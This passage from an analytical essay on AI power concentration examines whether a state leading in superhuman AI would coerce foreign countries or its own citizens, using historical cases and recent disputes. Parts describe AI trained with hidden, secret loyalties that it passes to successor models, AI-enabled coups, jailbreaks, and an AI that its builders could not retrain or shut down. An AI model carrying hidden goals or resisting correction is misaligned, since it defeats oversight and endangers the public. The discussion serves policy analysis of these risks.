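Premise 4 is that a state able to defeat its neighbours or take over their markets would use that power against them, though it might leave them alone. It could do anything from demanding better trade terms to launching an attack that ended another country's independence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call such an attack "trampling" and ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never do this.

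### Why a holder might use its advantage

Governments avoid many wars because they would lose more than they could gain by fighting. If superhuman AI let a government win quickly and with few casualties, that reason for peace would disappear. A country's peaceful record would then be a poor guide to how it would behave. Patell and Guest add that foreign anger might matter little to a state that no longer needed other countries' cooperation.

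The holder might also attack out of fear. A trailing state that is harmless today could have its own superhuman AI in a few years, and the holder might prefer to stop it while that is still easy. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report written for the Pentagon, describes the Roman peace as the result of attacking one supposed threat after another until none remained. Britain did something similar on a smaller scale in 1807, when it bombarded Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, and took the Danish fleet so that Napoleon could not use it.

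Even a well-meaning government cannot guarantee that its successors will be well-meaning too. If each new president had a 5 percent chance of being willing to abuse the advantage, the chance of getting at least one such president in ten would be about 40 percent. The advantage might also change the people who held it, since no official has ever had that much power.

### Why it might hold back

Conquest would add little to the income of a very rich state. In the earlier growth example, a leader's output rose from 60 to 6,000 while a follower's rose from 40 to 118. Seizing the follower's whole economy would have increased the leader's income by two-thirds at the start, but by only 2 percent at the end. By then the leader could have doubled the follower's income by giving away 2 percent of its own. Greed is therefore a stronger motive for conquest early on, when war is still expensive, than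 later, when war might be cheap.

The argument is weaker for things that nobody can make more of. Land, minerals and military positions would still be scarce, and their owners might refuse to sell. Wealth would not remove fear either, because a poor country with nuclear weapons could still do enormous harm.

Trade gives the holder another reason for peace. An occupied country usually produces less, because skilled people leave, strike or work badly, so buying its goods can be cheaper than taking them. But if robots could run the factories, the holder would need the land and machines more than the workers.

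Law and public opinion could restrain a democratic holder, though perhaps not by much. The US Constitution requires Congress to approve a war, but presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 without its approval. In 2014 members of Congress proposed a law requiring the president to consult Congress on combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that a surprise attack with AI-designed weapons might not meet either condition. They also doubt that voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy if the United States gained from it.

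### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest thing to a test of premise 4 is the period between July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb, and August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The United States alone had the most powerful weapon ever made, and it did not attack its main rival, for reasons historians disagree about.

One explanation is that the United States could not have won easily. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter, puts the American stockpile at 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them. A team of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could prepare two a day, so preparing the 1948 stockpile would have taken almost a month. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a simulated attack in late 1948, no crew hit its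 target. American intelligence expected that in a war the Soviet army, with about 175 divisions, would overrun continental Europe in around six months.

American officials gave similar reasons in *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's secret strategy review of April 1950. They thought an atomic attack alone would not make Moscow surrender, and that the resulting long war would cripple Western Europe.

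Others emphasise morality. The report for the Office of Net Assessment describes Americans' aversion to starting wars as probably the most important reason. Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, gives much of the credit to President Truman, who had come to associate the bomb with the slaughter of civilians. In July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, the military asked him for custody of the bombs, which a civilian agency held. According to Wellerstein, Truman told the generals and officials that "this isn't a military weapon" and turned them down. But he never ruled out using the bomb. That September he approved a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons in a war, and said he would order their use if he had to.

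American leaders may also have thought a war unnecessary. The diplomat George Kennan argued that Stalin was more patient than Hitler and that Soviet communism would eventually collapse if the West contained it. Washington also tried to prolong the monopoly by means short of war. It sought control of the world's known uranium, and in 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which the United Nations would have supervised all nuclear industry. The United States would have given up its bombs but kept its unique experience of making them, which would have helped it win any later race.

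Some people did support attacking first. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, although leaders were often cryptic about it. Perkins writes in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that the philosopher publicly supported a form of it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg admitted that his own research had proved him wrong about how common such thinking was. Two reviewers of Trachtenberg's book in Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, find him a little too enthusiastic on this point.

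The United States also benefited from the monopoly without going to war. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe during the Berlin crisis, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Soviet leaders privately feared an American nuclear attack if war broke out, and they backed down in Iran, Turkey and eventually Berlin. There is little direct evidence that the bomb decided their actions in Berlin. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that the United States has persistently used nuclear weapons to protect its freedom of action. Yet in 1950 the National Security Council wrote that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force an agreement on Moscow.

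A lead in superhuman AI could be sudden and probably temporary, like the American nuclear monopoly. But premise 4 is about a state that could win easily, and the United States of 1948 could not. Its restraint is good evidence that a democracy may decline to start a long and difficult war, but much weaker evidence that it would decline to start a short and easy one. Truman's feelings are more encouraging, because he objected to what the bomb did to people, not to its limited military value. But a safeguard that depends on one person can weaken. During the Korean War, Truman transferred a few bombs to military custody. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* describes the transfer as part of an unspoken bargain that let him dismiss the popular General Douglas MacArthur.

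The United States was also generous to its allies in these years. It gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, which NSC 68 credits with helping to check communism there. A holder with no serious rival to check would not have that reason to be generous.

### Britain's industrial lead

Britain used its industrial lead much more aggressively. In 1839 it went to war with China after Chinese officials destroyed opium belonging to British merchants. Its steamships could travel up rivers and against the wind, and China had nothing comparable. In the 1842 peace treaty, China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars. A second war, from 1856 to 1860, opened more ports and led China to legalise opium imports.

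Domestic opposition did not stop either Opium War. In April 1840 the House of Commons came within nine votes of condemning the government over the first. In March 1857 it did condemn the government over the second, by 16 votes. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, called an election and won.

The British conquest of India began before Britain industrialised. The East India Company gained control of Bengal between 1757 and 1765 with an army of mostly Indian soldiers. Industry mattered more afterwards, when cheap machine-made British cloth took markets from Indian weavers. In the 1890s the colonial government taxed imported cotton goods to raise money, but it also taxed cloth from Indian mills so that British manufacturers would not be at a disadvantage.

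Economists still argue about how much Britain took from India. Under British rule, India exported more than it imported, and much of the surplus paid for pensions, administration and debt in Britain. Indian nationalists called this the "drain". The economic historian Angus Maddison put it at roughly 1 percent of India's income a year between the late 1860s and 1930. The economist Utsa Patnaik estimates the total for 1765 to 1938 at about $45 trillion, much of it interest that she adds at 5 percent a year up to the present. At that rate, £1 taken in 1800 would have grown to almost £38,000 by 2016.

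The historian Tirthankar Roy objects that an export surplus does not measure a loss, because part of it paid for foreign capital and skilled staff that India used. Supporters of the drain theory reply that Indians had never agreed to buy these services, and that the payments also covered the cost of ruling India. Consent matters for AI as well. A country may gain from freely spending 2.5 percent of its output on foreign AI, but might not gain from spending 1 percent under threat.

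Britain had better weapons and cheaper goods than the countries it coerced, as a leader in superhuman AI would. But its empire depended on soldiers, clerks and local allies, and Indians' refusal to cooperate helped to end British rule. AI could do much of the work these people did, which would remove one way subject peoples have resisted. Britain was also more careful with countries that could hurt it, and fought no war to open the ports of the United States or Germany. A holder of superhuman AI might show the same caution towards a nuclear-armed rival but none towards a middle power.

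### What the June 2026 order says about intent

The export order does not look like an attempt to coerce allies, though some French politicians saw it as part of a strategy of domination. If Washington had wanted to coerce them, it would probably have made a demand and restored access to those that agreed. It cut off friends and enemies alike, and Anthropic, not any foreign government, had to meet the conditions for lifting the order. Leicht traces the order to domestic security worries and thinks foreign governments were wrong to assume it was about them because it was so bad for them.

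The order is therefore strong evidence that American supply is unreliable but weak evidence that Washington wants to dominate anyone. The difference affects what allies should do, because a reserve model protects a hospital from an accidental cut-off, but a government facing deliberate coercion also needs some way to deter it.

Allies still have reason to worry about how such decisions will be made. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests. Foreign users have no say in what those interests are. The order also demonstrated a tool that a later government could use deliberately. In The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), the columnist Ross Douthat calls the order a warning that Washington would control the "on-off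 switch" for economies that run on American AI, though he accepts that fears of vassalage may be too alarmist.

### Recent pressure on allies and partners

Disputes in which the United States did make demands are better evidence of intent. In March 2025 it stopped giving Ukraine military aid and intelligence, then resumed both about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. That June, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a digital services tax that would have fallen mainly on American companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later. In January 2026 he threatened eight European countries, including Denmark, with tariffs unless the United States could buy Greenland. He withdrew the threat after four days.

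The United States has long put this kind of pressure on its allies. In the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues, Richard Betts is convinced by Trachtenberg's examples of "brutal" American diktats to European allies during the Cold War. In his interview with Reed, Leicht predicts that Washington would treat any allied project to build a frontier model similarly. He thinks it might impose tariffs on unrelated goods or withhold intelligence, including on Ukraine.

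How well this pressure works depends partly on the target's alternatives. Ukraine had no good substitute for American intelligence, whereas the European Union could threaten tariffs of its own. China, the other likely holder, restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods after Australia called in 2020 for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Australian exporters found other buyers for much of what they could no longer sell to China, and Australia did not give in. A country that depended on a single supplier of superhuman AI would be in a position more like Ukraine's.

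These cases support a limited version of premise 4, in which a powerful state uses other countries' dependence to win concessions, even from its friends. They are not evidence that it would conquer those countries. The Greenland dispute comes closest to such evidence, because the demand was for an ally's territory.

### Making restraint believable

A holder that meant no harm would still have trouble proving it. In Patell and Guest's simple model of this commitment problem, a holder's promise not to abuse its advantage is believable only if it would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain from the abuse. Superhuman AI could make that gain so large that no loss of reputation would match it. Money spent in advance as a sign of good faith does not help, because the holder has lost it whether or not it keeps its word. An aggressive state would also gladly pay to avoid an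 attack while it was still building its AI.

The holder could instead try to build restraint into the AI. Developers write model specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave, and train the model to follow them. A specification could require the AI to respect other states' sovereignty and to refuse to help attack them, even on the president's orders. If this worked perfectly, the government could not use the AI for conquest.

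Developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable, as the jailbreaks of Fable 5 showed. An AI that refused to design weapons might still do ordinary research that people could turn into weapons. The government could also build a new AI without the rule. To prevent that, the old AI and every later generation would have to refuse to help develop any successor that lacked the rule.

The promise would be completely binding only if the government could not retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it or destroy its data centres. That would give the AI permanent power over the state that built it. Many voters would reject this, and if the AI turned out to have the wrong goals, nobody could correct them.

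Foreign governments would also want proof. Patell and Guest list two things they would have to believe:

1. Every advanced AI that they know about lacks the ability or the willingness to help attack them.
2. There are no advanced AIs that they do not know about.

Inspectors could check the first by reading the specification and giving the AI thousands of forbidden requests. Such tests can reveal a failure but cannot prove that none exists. Anyone with the model's parameters can cheaply retrain it after the tests to stop refusing, so inspectors would need to confirm that the armed forces were running the version they had examined. To check the second, they would have to track large amounts of computing power across the country and rule out secret data centres. The holder might refuse either inspection to protect its secrets, as it might refuse inspections to enforce a halt.

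Even a perfect inspection of the AI would not show whether the promise was binding. Foreign governments would also have to judge whether the holder's army, officials and other AI systems could overpower an AI that refused to obey, much as they would try to predict the winner of a civil war.

Patell and Guest also consider physical guarantees. The holder could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them over the internet. The host could destroy the chips if the holder attacked anyone, unless the holder seized them at the same moment. The holder could also fit its weapons with locks that disabled them inside another country's territory. This would be easier to check than a ban on striking first, because the lock would only have to detect where the weapon was, not who had started the war. Other states would still have to make sure that the holder had no weapons without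 locks. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today.

Restraint can reduce the risk of war even if it is not certain. In the earlier example of a rival deciding whether to strike first, attacking made sense once the leader had more than a 22 percent chance of getting decisive AI, assuming the leader would certainly abuse it. If the rival thinks the leader is 60 percent likely to get the AI, it does better to wait as long as it puts the chance of abuse below 37 percent. Several imperfect measures together might bring that estimate below 37 percent, such as regular diplomacy, a published specification and stronger congressional control over the use of force.

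An AI that refused to attack other states would still do little to protect them from economic pressure, because a government does not need its AI's help to cut off a foreign customer or raise the price. Even an AI that followed its specification perfectly could not have prevented the June order.

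## Whether the holder would turn it on its own population

Premise 5 is that the holder of superhuman AI would use its advantage against its own citizens, who, unlike foreign governments, cannot respond with missiles, alliances or sanctions. Its ability to turn the AI on them depends largely on how much it still needs their cooperation.

### Why rulers need people

Even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order. When hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power in August 1991, commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal does not always work. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square, but the government found other officers who would.

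Suppose a plot to seize power needs 50 people, and each has a 95 percent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 cooperate is about 8 percent. If AI does the work of 45 of them, the chance that the other five all cooperate is about 77 percent. Real soldiers influence one another, so one refusal can encourage many more, and a plot that seems to be winning can bring doubters along. AI that always obeys its leader would remove the possibility of refusal from every role it fills.

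### Seizing power without accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025). They consider AI that can control robots and is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They expect the main threat to come from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

A leader could insist on AI that is openly loyal. If an army replaced its soldiers with robots during a crisis, it would seem natural for the robots to follow the president's orders, since the president is the commander-in-chief. The developer might train them to obey both the president and the law but, in the rush, not settle what they should do when the two conflict. Some of the robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

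An AI's loyalty to one person could also be secret. The head of an AI company might have the company's AI train its successor to serve him while appearing to serve everyone, and that successor could train the next model the same way. If AI did all the research, no employee would need to know. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it, although in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover.

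Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. They might use it to hack an army's robots, build weapons in secret or plan an election campaign that no rival could match. This would be possible even if the armed forces used no AI.

| What the plotters gain | The check it removes | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | Subordinates who refuse or report illegal orders | Train AI to put the law first, and divide command of military AI among several people |
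| AI with a secret loyalty | Inspections before an army or ministry uses the AI | Independent audits of models and training data, and several suppliers |
| Exclusive use of the best AI | Opponents with similar abilities | Disclose what unreleased models can do, and share them with legislators and auditors |

The plotters would not need to control a whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the fight. Buying robots from several suppliers therefore gives only limited protection. Suppose three companies each provide a third of an army's robots, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of having built in a secret loyalty. The chance that all the robots are compromised falls from 10 percent with one supplier to 0.1 percent with three, but the chance that at least some are rises to 27 percent. Three suppliers are safer than one only if the other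 robots would stop the compromised ones and the companies did not all design their robots with the same developer's AI.

An elected leader could gain control more slowly, without a coup. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. A president could use cheap AI to search every political opponent's tax returns, permits and business dealings for minor offences, and prosecute only the opponents. Each prosecution might be lawful. The president could also more easily replace officials who objected, including those in electoral commissions and other bodies meant to restrain the president.

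Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader might remove many of the countermeasures, but still thinks they would help, because some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Leaders who do not know which of them will get that opportunity also have a reason to agree on protections now. Forethought's case rests mostly on reasoning and invented scenarios, since nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup. It shows that AI could make a coup much easier but gives no way to estimate how many leaders would attempt one.

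### A state that no longer needs taxpayers

Citizens could also lose their influence without anyone plotting against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their people partly because they depend on them. States that needed educated workers built schools, and states that needed large, motivated armies had reason to extend political rights. If AI did the work and profits from AI funded the government, a healthy and educated population would bring in little extra revenue. Some writers call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that many political scientists blame for bad government in oil-rich countries.

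Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to loosen other ties between governments and citizens besides taxes. If a government today treats its soldiers and police too badly, or harms the communities they come from, those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated forces would have no families in those communities. AI could also write and interpret laws that had become too complicated for most people to challenge. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

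Competition between countries would make this hard to resist, because a government that kept human soldiers and officials for the sake of democracy might fall behind one that automated them. The fear behind premise 6 could therefore help bring about the danger in premise 5, even in a country whose leaders didn't want to oppress anyone.

One objection is that democracies already look after many people who pay little tax. Pensioners receive far more from most rich countries' governments than they contribute, and politicians court them because they vote. If votes are enough, losing the tax revenue from workers need not lead a government to neglect them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that voters have never had to rely on elections alone. Today's voters can also strike, protest or refuse to enforce an unpopular law, and nobody knows how long a government would respect their votes if it had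 nothing else to fear from them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they commonly assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is a good reason to doubt the scenarios as forecasts, but it matters less for premise 5, which concerns what a state would do once it had a large lead in superhuman AI.

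No government is close to funding itself from AI income yet. The US government collects about $5 trillion a year, mostly from taxes on individuals' incomes and wages. At recent rates, the entire annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI combined would equal little more than 2 percent of that.

### What oil did to governments

Oil states are the nearest historical equivalent, because their governments can collect a large income without taxing most of their citizens. Ross (2015) reviews research on the resource curse and finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

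Others dispute this. Countries with oil may have been undemocratic for other reasons, so comparing them with countries that have none can mislead. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) instead tracks individual countries, using data from 1800 to 2006, and finds no systematic tendency for oil or mineral wealth to produce dictatorship.

Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The big oil change* (2014). They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced resource curse from about 1980. During the 1970s, many governments in developing countries took over oil profits that had previously gone to foreign companies. If that explains the change, AI revenue could have the same effect only if it reached the state rather than going entirely to foreign shareholders.

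*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Some of that could reflect a worldwide trend, so the paper also compared each country with the average trend among the oil producers in its sample.

| Countries | Rise in democracy score after 15 years, relative to trend |
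|---|---|
| All 36 | 9 percentage points |
| Peaked before 1980 | 8 points (not statistically significant) |
| Peaked after 1980 | 13 points |
| Peaked after 1980, larger producers | 20 points |

The last row covers only six countries. Other changes fit the theory that oil money protects rulers. Ten years after the peak, government revenue was lower by about 10 percent of GDP. Pro-democracy protests and electoral competition began to increase soon after the peak, while state violence did not change at first and fell sharply about ten years later. The countries still remained much less democratic than those without oil.

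Institutions that exist before the money arrives seem to matter a great deal. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and saw signs of a resource curse when they didn't control for earlier democratic institutions. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that Guyana's huge recent oil discovery has not fundamentally changed its politics. Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, and it has stayed one.

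Autocracies with oil have also differed greatly in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when it was still 109 in Equatorial Guinea. One explanation is that rulers spend on the public when they fear a revolt, as Oman's rulers had reason to.

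On this evidence, an established democracy such as the United States would have a reasonable chance of surviving a large influx of AI income. But the comparison with oil probably understates the danger. Rulers of oil states must still pay people to guard them and break up demonstrations, and those people can change sides. Advanced AI could provide the money and do that work as well. Oil also runs out, which seems to eventually give citizens back some of their influence.

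### Facial recognition and unrest in China

There is already some direct evidence of a government using AI for political control. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese police purchases of facial recognition, which identifies people in camera footage. They matched 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts to see whether a prefecture (a subdivision of a province) bought more of this AI in the three months after unrest.

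The method compares each prefecture with itself at other times and removes changes that affected the whole country in a given quarter. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest led to a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in police purchases of AI. That means about 18 more incidents in a quarter were followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per prefecture each quarter.

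Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The economists used the weather to test this. If protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people gather in a particular town, but it has no obvious direct effect on police contracts. When they counted only the unrest that the weather helped explain, the effect of unrest on purchases was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

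Weather that usually increases unrest increased it less where the police had already bought more AI, which suggests that the technology worked. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the explanation is probably not that places with more police AI were richer or more modern.

Police forces that bought more AI later hired fewer staff, and a larger share of the jobs were skilled desk work. This is a small, early version of the change that worries Davidson and his colleagues, because a force with fewer officers has fewer people who might refuse an order.

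The purchases also helped China's AI industry. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49 percent, and some of these were for commercial customers. Such a contract also tripled the likelihood that a company would begin exporting. Repression at home thus helped finance products that other governments could buy. A ruler can use AI against the public without controlling the most capable systems, so a version of premise 5 could apply to trailing states too.

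Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. They studied a government that was already authoritarian, so their results cannot show that AI would make a democracy repressive. Their data also end before language models became widely available. A language model could read millions of private messages to find out who is planning a protest, while facial recognition can show who attended one.

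A newer study looks for warning signs in democracies as well. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They included American cameras that read number plates, British police vans with facial recognition, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China. The authors had expected large differences between political systems, but found many of the same risky features in all of them:

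- Governments took data collected for ordinary administration and used it for policing or political punishment.
- Gaps in regulation meant that little deterred misuse.
- Staff who were supposed to check the AI's results did not always do so.
- Some systems recorded traits, such as ethnicity, that could identify vulnerable groups.

Sania and colleagues worked from public documents and did not measure how much harm each system caused. They also chose systems that fitted their subject, so the study cannot show how common these features are. It does suggest that a democracy could unintentionally build many of the tools needed for repression, which a later government would inherit.

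### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The clearest recent test of whether a company can restrain its own government began in July 2025, when Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion.

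In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

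Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one of the designations was unlawful, finding that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on how to use AI (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work.

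On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

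None of this proves that the Pentagon planned to spy on Americans or to let AI kill without human approval. It asked for lawful uses only, and a government can reasonably object to a private company deciding what its armed forces may do. But a promise to obey the law gives little protection against surveillance that the law permits, and the law was not written for AI. American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such data into a file on almost everyone.

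The dispute also shows a weakness in the countermeasures that Davidson and his colleagues propose. They considered contract terms one of the stronger protections because a government cannot change them on its own. But Hegseth could exclude the company and look for another supplier without changing the terms. The company's competitors could see that they might be excluded too if they refused.

### What might still protect citizens

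American courts did restrain the government in this case, at least in San Francisco, but they were slow. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed on 2 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled. A contract dispute can wait that long, but if a president were using AI to arrest opponents or replace the army's commanders, a judgment six months later might come too late. The court would also still rely on others to enforce it.

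A federal country also divides power geographically. American states run elections and have their own courts, and states and cities employ most police. Governors normally command the National Guard in their states, although the president can take control of it. These arrangements would make it hard for a president to rig an election or enforce unpopular laws everywhere with today's workforce. They would matter less if the federal government could replace uncooperative local officials with AI, or had robots that state police could not resist.

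When several competing AI companies have similar models, they can check one another's AI for secret loyalties, and no single company can coerce the government by withholding its own. But a government that wants help with something objectionable needs only one company to agree. If each of five companies independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse would be only 33 percent. A shared rule against giving such help, set by law or adopted by the whole industry, would avoid this problem.

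Citizens could use AI to defend themselves. A small newspaper could search thousands of pages of government contracts for signs of abuse, and a defendant who could not afford a good lawyer could still answer a politically motivated lawsuit. For this reason, Davidson and his colleagues recommend wide access to AI that is good at strategy. Open-weight models would be especially valuable, since the government could not switch off the copies people already had. But these models lag behind the best ones, and even excellent legal help offers little protection against armed drones.

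The most direct replacement for a soldier's conscience would be AI that refuses illegal orders. If it worked, it could be better, because a well-trained AI would not fear its commander or want a promotion. But deciding which orders are illegal is difficult. Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders the army to close the legislature, the attorney general calls the order lawful, and a judge calls it unlawful. An AI that accepted the president's legal advice would provide no protection, while one that followed its own reading of the constitution could decide who governed the country.

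Davidson and his colleagues think military AI should sometimes refuse an order even when its commander insists that the order is legal. They also suggest simpler rules that leave less to judgement. One would forbid autonomous weapons to fire on the country's own citizens, so human soldiers would have to deal with a rebellion, and they could still refuse. Another would require several officials to approve any large operation.

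The Washington ruling makes such refusals harder to introduce, because a developer that trains its model to reject some government orders now risks being treated as a danger to national security. Congress could reduce that risk by passing a law that requires any AI the armed forces buy to include the refusals. Legislators, rather than a company, would then choose the limits, and would do so publicly. They would also need independent experts to check that the AI followed those limits, which depends on how much technical skill the government has.

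### Whether a national project would raise the risk

Governments that accept premise 6 often consider putting their best researchers and chips into one national project. Davidson and his colleagues advise against this unless it is necessary to reduce other dangers. No outsider would understand the project's methods well enough to find a secret loyalty in its AI, and the AI could not be trusted to inspect itself. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to offer its best models to anyone else. The government and armed forces would depend on the same AI, so any hidden flaw in it would affect them all.

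But a single project could protect its models better against theft, spend more on safety and avoid a race between companies. The choice therefore depends partly on whether AI seems more likely to escape human control or to obey a leader who misuses it. Forethought recommends that any national project remain a partnership with private companies, let several organisations sell access to its models, and answer to courts, the legislature and preferably allied countries.

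The danger is greatest in the country that leads the world in AI. If a small group seized power there, it might also dominate other states, so foreigners have an interest in how that country governs its AI. In a middle power, a national project would add to the domestic risk only if it gave the government AI that others in the country could not get. The government would have no monopoly if newspapers, companies and opposition parties could still buy better American models, but it would gain one if it banned those models to protect its own developer or if the United States withheld them.

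A government that bought foreign AI instead of building its own could still use it to watch its citizens, and the supplier might have built in a secret loyalty to itself. But a foreign company could refuse to help with repression, and the government would find it harder to punish than a domestic company.

A coalition of democracies, such as the one Leicht proposes, might be the safest way for middle powers to build a frontier model. No prime minister could change the AI's rules without the other members' consent, and each government's auditors could check whether another had made the AI loyal to itself. That protection would end if every member received its own copy of the parameters, because any member could then retrain its copy to obey its own leaders.

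## Whether a government must match the AI companies on its own soil

Citizens may have as much to fear from the companies that build AI as from a government that misuses it. In the United States, a few private developers hold the most capable models, and a government with much weaker ones might be unable to protect itself or anyone else from those companies. Some people conclude that the state must match its own companies regardless of what other countries do. This problem is mainly American, because China's rulers already command their developers and most other countries have no frontier developer.

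### What a weaker government could not do

A government that cannot test a model as well as its developer can has to take the developer's word about how dangerous the model is. Drug regulators don't make drugs, but they decide which trials a company must run and keep the drug off the market until they have seen the results. AI companies mostly choose their own tests. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations told Senate leaders that neither lawmakers nor the public had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do" (ARI, 2026).

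A company whose AI was better at strategy and persuasion could also outmanoeuvre the officials who regulate it. It could find loopholes in a draft rule, predict which arguments would sway which legislators, and prepare an answer to every objection. Segal points out that companies could set technical and safety standards themselves and so limit what governments can later require. Companies already try to write their own rules. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Critics had criticised the draft in detail within three days, so Anthropic could not yet out-argue all of them.

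The third worry is that a company might gain powers that nobody could check. Segal thinks a developer with superintelligence could seize power through cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons. Long before that, a government might depend on a company too heavily to discipline it. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the armed forces were using Claude in operations in Iran.

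Officials can deal with much of this without building a frontier model. They have to test a model to judge its dangers, and they have to use one about as good as the company's to keep up with its lawyers and strategists. A government would need to build its own only if it could neither buy the best models nor compel companies to share them.

A government that buys AI models slowly, though, would fall behind the companies that make them. If time horizons keep doubling at the rate METR reports, a model that takes an agency a year to approve and install will have about a tenth of the time horizon of its developer's latest model.

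### One company outgrowing the world

In the Forethought paper, Davidson sketches the extreme version of the third worry, in which a single company outgrows the rest of the world. The first company to automate AI research turns its lead into a monopoly, perhaps by sabotaging its rivals. To keep the monopoly, it fights antitrust cases, warns that breaking it up would wreck the economy, and tries to make the government dependent on its services.

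The company would then control nearly all of the world's high-quality mental work, but it would still need factories and machines. Even if it spent $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, it would need 400 years to buy the world's roughly $400 trillion of productive capital. The company would have to build robots and factories that could produce more of themselves, and do it before another developer caught up.

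In Davidson's calculation, a company reaches $512 trillion ($1 trillion × 2⁹) only if its capital doubles every month. He also assumes that the company already has $1 trillion of this capital and nine months left, an assumption he calls generous. If the capital doubled more slowly, the company would have far less than it needs.

| Time for the capital to double | Capital after nine months |
|---|---|
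| 1 month | $512 trillion |
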